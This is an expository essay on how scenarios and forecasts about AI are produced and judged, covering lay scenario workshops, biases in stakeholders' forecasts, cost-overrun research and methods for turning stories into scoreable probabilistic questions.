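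A prompt can also ask only for good outcomes. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, held workshops with 76 laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany about a desirable future with generative AI. The participants worked in 14 groups:

1. Each group tried out AI tools, read summaries of local news reports and chose education, public services or the arts as its topic.
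2. It started from a "what if" question, such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard in education. It mapped the consequences, then the consequences of those, for up to four rounds.
3. The facilitator handed out cards with critical questions about known risks.
4. The group voted on which consequences to discuss and rated how likely and how serious they were.
5. It described a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it.

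All 14 groups included generative AI in their desirable future. Hohendanner and colleagues call this noteworthy because the groups were free to leave it out. But every "what if" question began with AI already in place, and the participants were volunteers who rated their interest in AI at about 4 out of 5. A group that strongly disliked the technology could still have rejected it, so the result is some evidence of these participants' attitudes, but much weaker evidence of the general public's.

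The topic also affects which risks people write about. Fake news was central to the news stories, but Hohendanner and colleagues report that no workshop group explicitly raised deliberate disinformation. Ten of the 14 groups had chosen education, where participants worried more about AI giving students wrong answers.

Background information can have a similar effect. In the news study, participants read about three limitations of generative AI: inaccuracy, poor attribution of sources, and bias. All three appeared in the stories, and inaccuracy was especially common. The writers may well have thought of these problems anyway, since the press had covered them widely by 2023. The study had no control group without the background information, which would have helped to show whether the information influenced the stories.

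The bonus also made the stories less like what a forecaster would write, because it rewarded creativity and specific detail. Tversky and Kahneman found that a detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable. This is a reasonable trade-off for vivid stories, as long as nobody reads them as predictions.

### Why a common theme isn't a likely one

The number of stories that contain a harm mainly measures how easily that harm comes to mind. Kieslich and colleagues were not surprised that all three groups wrote about disinformation and job losses, because both were prominent in public debate. They also noticed that Polish participants connected Russia's war against Ukraine with AI disinformation. A war in a neighbouring country is a good reason to think about disinformation, but such a war would have made the theme more common whether or not AI made the problem worse.

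Leaving a harm out of a scenario isn't evidence that the writer considers it unlikely. With 300 words and one plot, she has to choose which harms to include. She may skip one because it is too obvious to make a good story, or because she can't think of a character who would experience it. Counting harms also gives them all equal weight, so a character's frustration with customer service adds as much to the total as mass unemployment.

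Even a perfect measure of what people expect would need a further step to become a forecast, because their expectations might be wrong. The news stories are set in about 2028, so someone could eventually compare them with events. But a story in which one fictional journalist loses her job to AI doesn't include an estimate of how many real journalists will lose theirs, or how probable that is.

### Whose concerns appear

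Most participants in the news study were White and well educated, and all reported speaking fluent English. The chatbot study also recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, and Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people with few digital skills. AI may affect these people in ways the typical Prolific user never sees, such as when a government office replaces its telephone line with a chatbot.

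The workshops show how much location can matter. All five Nigerian groups wanted more people to know about generative AI and use it, for example to make up for a lack of resources in schools. No German or Japanese group listed this as a requirement. Participants also disagreed about whom to trust to make AI safe. In Nigeria, 72% trusted the companies that develop it, more than trusted any other institution. The most popular choice in Germany (74%) and Japan (70%) was an international safety institute run by experts.

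The samples of 23 to 30 volunteers per country are too small and self-selected to represent Nigerians, Germans or Japanese, and Hohendanner and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But a project that recruited only in Germany would probably have missed the Nigerian groups' main concern.

Kieslich and colleagues tested whether nine personal characteristics, including age, income and interest in AI, were associated with describing desirable or undesirable impacts. One of the 18 associations was statistically significant: 59% of White participants described undesirable impacts, compared with 44% of other participants. With 18 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result by chance. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and underpowered.

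### The case for asking laypeople

These studies collect stories to broaden the range of impacts considered, which is a good answer to the complaint that stories are poor forecasts. Impact assessments usually rely on experts or published research, and experts can share blind spots. People who use a technology, or work alongside it, know things about their own lives that a specialist may never consider. A regulator also has to know that a harm is possible before anyone can estimate its probability, and preventing it is usually easier before the technology is in wide use.

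Stories can also include details that a list of risks leaves out. "Misinformation" is a standard entry on such lists, but the news stories show different ways it happens. In one, a journalist has to decide whether to use an unreliable AI tool or spend more time on his own research. In others, someone spreads falsehoods on purpose. Giving newsroom staff more time to check facts could help in the first case but won't stop a propagandist. Kieslich and colleagues argue that such details help identify who is responsible for a harm.

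Another argument for involving laypeople is democratic and doesn't depend on how well they predict a technology's effects. People who will live with the technology should have some say in how society uses it.

The news study offers some evidence that laypeople add to what experts produce. The stories contained more about economic pressure and moral dilemmas in media work than earlier expert-led lists of the risks of language models and image generators. Participants also proposed measures that the researchers had not seen in the debate about the EU's AI Act, such as allowing only vetted staff to use generative AI. In the chatbot study, one writer worried that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another that isolation would lower the birth rate.

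A simple calculation shows why it helps to have many writers. If a share q of the people in a group would write about a certain harm, the chance that at least one of n writers does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If only one person in a hundred would choose to write about a particular harm, 40 stories have a 33% chance of including it and 119 stories have a 70% chance. But if nobody in the group would think of the harm, collecting more stories from them won't help, and it would be better to recruit different people or change the prompt.

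Experts also notice harms that laypeople miss. None of the 119 news stories mentioned the environmental costs of generative AI, which expert lists regularly include. Kieslich and colleagues note that their prompt directed attention to the media, and they recommend scenario-writing as a complement to expert assessment. Two of the 14 workshop groups, however, raised environmental harm.

Nobody has shown that the additional harms are real. A comparison with expert lists can show that laypeople wrote about different harms, but not that those harms will happen. Kieslich and colleagues say that some of their scenarios may not be fully plausible, and suggest that experts or members of the public rate the likelihood and severity of the impacts in a later study. In the chatbot study, they describe the benefit more modestly as guidance on "where to look first". For that purpose, a few far-fetched stories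 do little damage, because someone can investigate and discard them.

### What computing researchers use scenarios for

Looking for risks is not the most common use of the method. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. The papers came from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and were published between January 2015 and January 2025. An average of two a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, compared with 15 in 2024. About a third were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

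The reviewers sorted the papers by main purpose.

| Purpose | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn stakeholders' needs and values | 22 | How older adults expect a voice assistant to give health information |
| Help marginalized groups imagine their own technological futures | 12 | Young Black adults designing future technologies |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | The television series *Black Mirror* in computer science teaching |
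| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | Dangers to children from internet-connected devices |
| Explore perceptions of new technologies | 5 | A device for sharing smells |

Calibration does not matter for most of these purposes. A scenario that makes computer science students think about ethics has served its purpose even if its events never happen. Only the ten papers about threats address questions close to those a risk assessor asks, and even these papers may be intended only to list threats.

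Barnett and colleagues also graded how much influence participants had. In 21 papers, the papers' researchers only consulted participants, for example by asking for ratings or feedback. In 13, participants could change scenarios that the researchers had started, and in 17, participants helped create the scenarios. Participants had at least an equal share of control over the whole process in only five papers. The other three papers involved no participants.

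"Participatory" doesn't always mean that laypeople wrote the stories. Non-experts were the sole authors in 20% of the papers and wrote with experts in another 27%. In a further 17%, experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts evaluated them. Even in the first two groups, researchers may have shaped some of the stories, since in about a third of all the papers they wrote scenarios from what they had observed in a community.

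The review doesn't show how often anyone checks such scenarios against reality. The reviewers recorded who wrote and evaluated the scenarios, what these contained and what they were for, but they list no variable for whether participants gave probabilities or whether anyone later compared the stories with events. The counts are a useful overview of the field. However, two of the four reviewers, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, also ran the news and chatbot studies, and the chatbot study is one of the 59 papers, so the reviewers' enthusiasm for the method isn't an independent endorsement.

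### Asking laypeople how likely a scenario is

The workshop groups rated likelihood on a scale from "unlikely" through "possible" to "highly possible". They used the ratings to compare consequences before choosing an aim, and the scale was good enough for that. It wouldn't work for measuring calibration, because nobody can say how often "possible" events should happen. One group might use the word for a 5% chance and another for a 50% chance. The scale is also too coarse for rare disasters, since chances of one in fifty and one in a million are both "unlikely".

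Numbers avoid the vagueness of words, but a survey form can still distort them. Suppose 100 people all believe that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the form accepts only whole percentages. If 80 of them enter 0% and 20 enter 1%, the average is 0.2%, which is 20 times what they believe. The median, 0%, is also wrong. A form that asks for "1 in how many" would let them enter 10,000.

People who find small probabilities hard to express may want examples for comparison, such as the chance of dying in a plane crash. But examples can become anchors, so a list of very rare events could pull the answers down and a list of common ones could pull them up. Small changes in wording had large effects in the experiments of Tversky and Kahneman and of Derbyshire and colleagues, so this risk is worth taking seriously.

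A single survey figure for the public's estimate of a remote AI risk is therefore hard to interpret. Randomly assigning people to different formats and publishing each format's result would be more informative. If the answers differ by a factor of a thousand, most respondents probably had no definite number in mind.

### Scenarios written by language models

The researchers in the news and chatbot studies disabled pasting into the text box to keep out AI-written stories. They still removed about one in eight of the on-topic stories in each study because they suspected AI use. In the chatbot study, they contacted 16 people whose stories an AI-text detector had flagged, and 14 withdrew without disputing the flag.

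Other studies deliberately use language models to write scenarios. Barnett and colleagues found two such studies among the 59 papers they reviewed. In one, by three of the reviewers, a model wrote many scenarios to explore how effective a policy under the EU's AI Act might be. The team later showed these scenarios to laypeople to make the harms concrete, and asked them to suggest new policies.

A model can write hundreds of stories cheaply and rewrite the same story with one condition changed. Researchers could show some people a story set in a country without a labelling law and others the same story with the law in force, then compare how harmful each group judges the outcomes to be. Human writers would find it difficult to produce such closely matched pairs. However, the comparison would measure how effective people think the law would be, and they could be wrong.

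Models are less promising for producing a wide range of ideas. When Kieslich and colleagues gave ChatGPT the instructions from their news study, it often produced stories with a very similar structure, which helped them recognize suspicious entries. A thousand stories from one model may therefore contain fewer different ideas than a hundred stories from a varied group of people. Laypeople can't make up for this if they only rate the model's stories. They would need a chance to add harms of their own, preferably before reading any.

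## How a stake in the outcome biases forecasts and scenarios

Unlike most of the laypeople who wrote these AI stories, founders, investors and campaigners often have a lot to gain from convincing people, and that can distort their forecasts in several ways.

Suppose the head of a start-up tells investors that her product will be ready in a year, and it takes two. She may have believed the date because she wanted it to be true. She may have planned step by step without allowing time for setbacks. She may have known it would take two years and said one to get the money. Or she may simply have guessed too low, while people who guessed higher never started a company. The table gives the usual names for these mechanisms and the evidence that would distinguish them.

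| Mechanism | Source of the error | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wishing (desirability bias) | Wanting an outcome raises its judged probability | People who receive a stake at random give higher probabilities than people with the same information and no stake |
| Planning from the inside (the planning fallacy) | The forecaster relies on her plan and neglects how similar projects went | The error shrinks when she starts from the record of similar projects, though she wants success as much as before |
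| Strategic misstatement | She states a number that she doesn't believe | Her private estimate differs from her public one |
| Selection | People with extreme estimates are more likely to enter the field or answer the survey | Entrants are too optimistic on average, but the larger group they came from is not |

Selection can make the forecasts of people with a stake much too optimistic, even when nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose 1,000 engineers each have a 20% chance of success if they start a company. Their own estimates of that chance follow a bell curve around 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only those whose estimate is above 35% go ahead, there will be about 67 founders, with an average estimate of 39%. That is about twice their actual chance, although having a stake didn't change any of their estimates.

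### Wishing

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover victory. Wishful thinking could explain this, but Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out other possible causes. Some people back a candidate because they expect him to win, and the same news can make a candidate look both attractive and strong. The review therefore includes only experiments that varied how much participants wanted an outcome they couldn't control.

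Most of these experiments used games of chance. Typically, participants saw a deck with a known share of marked cards and said whether they expected to draw one. Drawing a marked card meant a gain in one condition and a loss in the other. Across 12 samples, wanting the card multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26, which is like predicting it 60% of the time instead of 40%. But when participants gave a probability or rated their confidence, the average effect was almost zero.

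*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* suggests that the difference arises because people often judge the odds realistically but lean towards what they want when they have to make an arbitrary guess. That is a good reason to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. However, when half the cards in a deck are marked, people can easily see the right probability, so their wishes can have little effect on their estimates.

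Krizan and Windschitl found that wanting an outcome had a small average effect on the probabilities people stated for contests and other events without known odds. The effect averaged 0.20 standard deviations across five experiments, with very mixed results. In two of them, members of arbitrarily formed darts teams rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy quiz categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, a pattern that wanting the teammate to win doesn't explain.

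According to *Not by desire alone*, later experiments have eased the doubts about desirability bias. One of them randomly assigned which outcome people wanted, and Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) found the bias even with a reward of up to $50 for accuracy. Wanting an outcome therefore probably does make people judge it more likely, though the effect may be modest. It's hard to say how far this applies to a founder who has put her savings into a company, because she has more reason than someone playing for a few dollars both to want a particular outcome and to forecast it accurately.

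### Writing a scenario about your own project

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked students to describe how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best-case scenario, some a worst-case one and some a realistic one. Raters scored each scenario's optimism from 1 to 10. The scenarios meant to be realistic averaged 7.4, much closer to the best cases (8.5) than to the worst cases (2.7). The realistic scenarios included an average of 0.5 problems, while the worst cases included almost six.

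The students then predicted when they would really finish, and the type of scenario they had written made no significant difference to their predictions. On average, they expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished right on it, and 20% were late, though nobody had expected to be.

Writing both kinds of scenario didn't help either. In another experiment, students who wrote a best case and a worst case, in either order, made predictions just as optimistic as those of students who wrote nothing. The worst case was more accurate than their predictions. Students in the experiment finished 0.7 days early on average, compared with 0.4 days early in the worst-case scenarios and 3 days early in the best-case scenarios.

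To find out why people ignored their own pessimistic scenarios, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write about completing their tax returns. Some wrote an optimistic scenario, in which they mailed the return 28 days before the deadline, and others a pessimistic one, in which they mailed it on the day of the deadline. Another 98 students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would finish. The writers' predictions for themselves were about the same whichever scenario they had written. But readers of the optimistic scenarios predicted 21.6 days before the deadline, and readers of the pessimistic ones predicted 6.4 days.

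The researchers conclude that the writers were motivated to disregard bad news about their own plans. Another explanation is that the writers already knew their own habits and learned nothing from a story they had been asked to write, while the readers had little other information. The researchers reply that the steps of a tax return are well known. But a reader who knows the steps still can't tell whether a particular student tends to put things off.

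The readers were also worse forecasters than the writers. Where the finishing date was known, writers were 3.4 days too optimistic on average. Readers of optimistic scenarios were 9.5 days too optimistic, and readers of pessimistic ones were 7.3 days too pessimistic. The story's tone had a large effect on readers' forecasts even though they had seen the writer's instructions and knew that the researchers had chosen the tone. People who read a scenario from an AI company or campaign group may be just as easy to sway, even if they know who wrote it.

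These results seem to conflict with Carroll's finding that imagining either candidate's victory made it seem more likely. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people think they can overcome obstacles in their own projects but can't do much about an election. If so, asking a developer for a pessimistic scenario about her own product may not change her forecast. Some of the same researchers had more success changing forecasts in an earlier study, where students based a scenario on when they usually finished similar tasks.

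### Promoters' forecasts: error or strategy?

Unlike the students, who had no obvious reason to mislead a psychologist, people who want a new railway can have a strong reason to mislead whoever pays for it. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the actual construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

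The abstract concludes that lying best explains the underestimates, though the article notes that its evidence isn't final proof. One argument is that honest mistakes should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes over the 70 years of data, and that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause when asked.

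These arguments help rule out random error as an explanation, but they are weaker against the planning fallacy, which also pushes forecasts in one direction. People may not know they are subject to it, so we shouldn't expect them to name it in an interview.

Selection can also produce one-sided errors, even when every estimate is honest. Suppose a government is choosing among three projects that would each cost $100 million. The cost estimates are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the government builds the project with the lowest estimate. That estimate will be too low seven times out of eight, and on average it will be $17 million below the true cost.

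Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that promoters have more reason to underestimate costs when they must win a vote than when money is allocated by a fixed formula. This could explain why roads have smaller overruns, since most US highway money is allocated by formula. But selection would also produce this pattern, because a low estimate doesn't help a project get chosen when projects don't compete.

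The best evidence of lying comes from interviews with planners. One told the transport researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost forecasts for a politician who wanted a federal grant. In a later study, another said that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. In both accounts, planners' private estimates differed from their public ones. The interviews show that planners sometimes misstate forecasts on purpose, but not how much of the 28% this explains.

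Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui rejected the explanation in 2018. According to a reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), they blame overruns on changes in project scope and complexity, and claim that no evidence supports "delusion" or "deception" as a cause. They would also measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, a later baseline that usually makes overruns look smaller.

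The reply is convincing about how common overruns are. In one of Love's own earlier studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects cost more than planned, even when measured against the contract price. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reasonably argue that planners who have repeatedly seen scope changes should allow for them. Their account of motives is less convincing because they treat delusion and deception as complementary, so almost any pattern of underestimates would fit it.

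The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) lists measures against deception, including strict audits of forecasts and criminal penalties for purposely misleading ones, but such penalties won't correct a forecast that its author sincerely believes.

### What an expert's employer tells us

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the costs of five energy technologies in 2030. It measured confidence by the width of each expert's 80% range relative to their median. Private-sector experts generally gave narrower ranges than academics and public-sector experts, although the effect varied by technology. Ranges were also 33% wider in person than online or by mail.

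Until the actual costs in 2030 are known, it's unclear whether people in industry know more or are just more overconfident.

Experts with a stake in a technology can be less optimistic about it than other experts. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, which used three elicitations from the US and Europe, found that industry experts' cost estimates were 32% higher than academics', and public-sector experts' were 14% higher. Industry experts who have built reactors may know more about why projects go over budget. They could also have an interest in high estimates, for example to argue for more public support. An analyst who assumed the industry experts were optimistic and raised their estimates would have widened the gap with the academics.

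### Who predicts early AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for similar patterns in 95 predictions of human-level AI, some of them from the 1950s. Over a third of the predictions put its arrival about 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that it will arrive just before the end of their own lives, which would be a sign of wishful thinking, and found no evidence for this.

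Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported that this came from a spreadsheet error, in which a column about how people arrived at their predictions was misread as a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this mistake.

AI Impacts found that people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as humans) expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap ranged from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to 60 or more years among the least optimistic. Selection is an obvious explanation, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend her career on it. Wishful thinking or better information could also explain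 the gap. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what people predicted before they chose their field. The predictions are also too old to be evidence of what either group expects now.

Two predictions with deadlines, both by leading figures in AI, show how such forecasts can miss. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. They plainly could not by 1985. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months the world would reach a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code." This was wrong for the software industry as a whole. Amodei later defended the prediction by pointing to teams at Anthropic, and his original wording did not specify whose code he meant.

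Both predictions gave dates that were too early, but two famous examples aren't enough to show that leaders of AI laboratories usually do this. People are more likely to remember a bold prediction that failed than a dull one that came true. A fair test would check every dated prediction a leader made over some period, including those nobody quoted.

### A scorecard without probabilities

The annual State of AI Report (2026) comes closer to that test. Its lead author, Nathan Benaich, invests in AI companies. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them and gives reasons. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

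This is more accountability than most commentators accept, but we can't tell from it whether the authors are calibrated, because they give no probabilities. Getting 33 of 69 predictions right would show almost perfect calibration if they thought each had a 50% chance, but bad overconfidence if they were 90% sure of each.

The partial hits add to the problem because the authors grade their own predictions. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. If the authors believed that each prediction had a 67% chance, they would be clearly overconfident under the first grading and perfectly calibrated under the second.

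The hit rate also depends on which questions the authors choose. They say they prefer to forecast unusual events, such as a specific deal collapsing, and that they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. A low hit rate on hard questions may reflect more skill than a high one on easy questions.

The errors go in both directions. The 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was too early. Another prediction was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it didn't. Investment was among the weakest topics in an analysis of the 2018–2024 editions, but that result is based on only four predictions, so it is almost no evidence about whether an investor's stake makes her forecasts worse.

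### The case for listening to insiders

An AI developer's inside knowledge would give her an unfair advantage on seed questions, but it can also make her real forecasts better. She may know next year's budget and what delayed the last model. She can also influence the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner who trains harder because she wants to win, and is therefore right to raise her estimate of her chance of winning.

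A biased insider can still be informative. The students' forecasts were too optimistic, but they were a good guide to who would finish early and who would finish late. If an insider has a long enough record, an analyst can measure her average error and subtract it from her later forecasts.

An analyst could correct transport estimates by adding 28% to each one, but the standard deviation of the overruns was 39 percentage points, so many corrected estimates would still be far off. A promoter who expects the correction can also lower her estimate further to cancel it.

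Insiders' knowledge is also most useful for questions about their own organization. The leader of an AI laboratory should be good at predicting when its next model will be released, but has less of an advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt it or how a parliament will respond. Amodei's forecast illustrates the risk of generalizing from one's own organization, since programmers at an AI company may adopt AI tools much sooner than programmers elsewhere.

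*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. It also treats capital investment as a useful signal because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game." Language models drafted most of the text, with researchers directing and checking it. Because the summary cites no study for either claim, readers have to judge both by the reasoning given.

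Heavy spending on AGI is some evidence that informed people take it seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is. If a $1 billion investment has a 10% chance of returning $20 billion, its expected return is $2 billion, so an investor can sensibly make it while believing that it will probably fail. Investors are also a selected group, because the most optimistic are the most likely to put money in.

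The recommendation of independence is more persuasive, but independent forecasters shouldn't ignore the companies. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that AI laboratories are best placed to track how much of their own research AI has automated. An independent group could collect these figures from the laboratories, check them and make its own forecasts.

### Applying the same standard to people who warn about AI

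Campaigners against AI risks also have a stake, as do researchers whose funding depends on those risks. Desirability bias should make people who dread a catastrophe underestimate its probability. If campaigners overestimate the danger, some other mechanism is probably responsible.

Selection could well explain this bias. In the earlier example, the founders were the engineers with the highest estimates of success. Similarly, the people who leave their jobs to campaign against AI are probably those with the highest estimates of disaster. Their average estimate could be much higher than the average among everyone who has looked at the question, even if they all reasoned carefully. Among people who join an AI company because they think the danger is small, the average could be much lower for the same reason.

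Someone who has spent years studying one route to catastrophe might also make the planner's mistake and neglect the many ways people could interrupt it. Campaigners can have strategic reasons to exaggerate, for instance if they think a false alarm does much less harm than a missed disaster. But having such a reason doesn't prove that a campaigner or a developer exaggerates. Proving that would take evidence like the planners' admissions to Wachs.

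It isn't always clear which way a stake will bias a forecast. A company that calls its next model dangerous may attract investors who take this as a sign that the model is powerful, or it may attract regulation. An academic with no money at stake may still have a reputation to protect after twenty years of telling people that AI is overrated. An analyst who discounts forecasts only when she dislikes the forecaster's stake will add her own bias.

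Forecasts can also change the outcome. If a government acts on a warning, the warning may look like a false alarm afterwards, and a confident prediction of progress may attract the money that makes it come true. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking the campaigner and the developer to each give a probability under the same stated conditions, such as no new AI law and no large change in investment before the deadline.

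## Turning scenarios into forecasts that can be scored

Many scenario planners would refuse to assign a probability to a scenario. They write several scenarios so that a group will prepare for futures it might otherwise ignore, and they fear that people would plan only for the one with the highest probability. Some also doubt that anyone knows enough to estimate the probability of events that depend on human choices decades from now.

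### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for over twenty years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It grouped them into four families, each with its own storyline, and chose six scenarios as illustrations. It described these six as equally sound and gave none of them a probability.

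In a 2001 article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if scenario writers won't estimate this, users who know less will make their own guesses.

Those guesses can depend on how the authors happened to group their scenarios. In 2007, the IPCC's best estimates of warming by the 2090s ranged from 1.8°C to 4.0°C across six illustrative scenarios, and only one was above 3.5°C. A reader who treats the six scenarios as equally likely will put the chance of more than 3.5°C at 17%. If she instead treats the four families they belong to as equally likely, she will get 8%, because the hottest scenario shares its family with two others.

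Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on social choices, which have no repeated trials from which to calculate frequencies. They feared that assigning probabilities would replace honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

Granger Morgan and David Keith agreed with Schneider in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008). They argued that detailed storylines make readers overconfident, partly through the conjunction fallacy, and that any single precise path has almost no chance of coming true. They wanted analysts to give probabilities for ranges of outcomes instead, and to look for all the ways an outcome could come about.

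Schneider was right that leaving out probabilities would not stop users from assuming them. A later scenario, RCP8.5, was designed as a high-emissions case, but many researchers called it "business as usual", as Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in 2020.

A rough probability is often enough to make a decision, though Grübler and Nakicenovic were also right that the numbers would be shaky. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%, so the planner only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2%. If she only wants to know whether her plan would survive a particular future, she doesn't need a probability.

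### From a story to questions

Suppose a workshop writes a story in which AI agents take over routine programming in 2027, software companies cut staff, and the US government steps in to help the people who lost their jobs. An analyst could split it into three dated questions:

- **A:** By the end of 2027, will an independent evaluator report that an AI agent completed at least 80% of a named set of week-long programming jobs?
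- **B:** Will official statistics show at least 10% fewer software developers in the US in May 2028 than in May 2026?
- **C:** By the end of 2029, will a federal law be in force that pays to retrain workers displaced by AI?

These questions are narrower than the story. An agent could pass the test without taking over much real programming, and the government could help with tax credits instead of retraining. The analyst has to accept some narrowing, because an outsider couldn't decide whether AI had "taken over routine programming".

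In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) made a vague phrase resolvable. They asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard math problems. AI's help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that its part of the solution is original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The question resolves to "no" if the institute that awards the prizes has not reported a solution. Despite this care, they had to drop a different question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

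Once the wording is settled, the analyst asks for the probability of each event by itself (a marginal probability) and for its probability given the earlier events (a conditional probability). Say an expert gives A a 60% chance and B a 35% chance. She then says that B has a 30% chance if A happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. These answers conflict, because the marginal probability of B has to be an average of the two conditional ones:

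P(B) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22

The analyst should show her the conflict and let her decide which number to change. Suppose she lowers B to 22% and then gives the chance of the law in each of the four possible situations.

| Situation | Its probability | Chance of the law in that situation | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B happen | 18% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Only A happens | 42% | 10% | 4.2% |
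| Only B happens | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Neither happens | 36% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.4% |

The full story has a 7.2% chance of happening, while the law has a 14.4% chance of passing. Half of the law's probability comes from futures the workshop didn't write about, so the story's probability would badly mislead a lobbyist who only wants to know whether the law will pass.

Other simple checks can catch inconsistent forecasts. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2028, and an expert's 25% quantile can't be above her median. These checks only test consistency, so an expert can pass them all and still be inaccurate.

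Suppose A happens and the other two events do not. Her Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for A, 0.3² = 0.09 for "B if A happens", and 0.1² = 0.01 for "C if only A happens". Nobody can score her answers about the other situations. She gave only an 18% chance that both A and B would happen, so the 40% in the table's first row, which the story's ending depends on, was unlikely to be tested.

Logarithmic scores for the separate steps add up to the score for the whole course of events. Hers are 0.511, 0.357 and 0.105, which sum to 0.973, the score for the probability she gave to the whole course, 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378. Scoring the workshop's story as a single claim would be much less informative. She would get an excellent Brier score of 0.072² = 0.005, but so would anyone who routinely gives detailed stories a low probability.

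### Choosing which questions to ask

An expert needs seven probabilities to fully describe three yes-or-no events, and 1,023 to describe ten. Analysts therefore have to pick a few questions, and the easiest to resolve often aren't the most important.

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed question clusters in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write several very different scenarios, then look for early signs that would distinguish them. They turn these signs into a cluster of short-term questions for a large group of forecasters. No single question has to capture the whole scenario, and the forecasters get scores within months.

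If planners expect a sign with 60% probability in scenario X and 20% in scenario Y, its appearance triples the odds of X against Y. Five such signs would multiply the odds by 243 if they were independent within each scenario, but if a single new model caused all five, they would shift the odds little more than one sign does. A cluster of signs chosen to distinguish X from Y may also give no indication of a future that no scenario describes.

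The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, developed a related method called conditional trees. Interviewers ask an expert which events by, say, 2030 would change her mind about a distant outcome. Each event becomes a branch of a tree, labeled with its probability and the probability of the distant outcome if that event happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 5% chance. One event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 13% if it happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't. If the event has probability c and the two estimates differ by d, learning the answer should improve the expected Brier score of her long-range forecast by

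c(1 − c)d²

In this example, the value is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0016. A question that has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and would move her estimate only to 5.5% or 4.5%, has a value of 0.000025, which is 1/64 as much.

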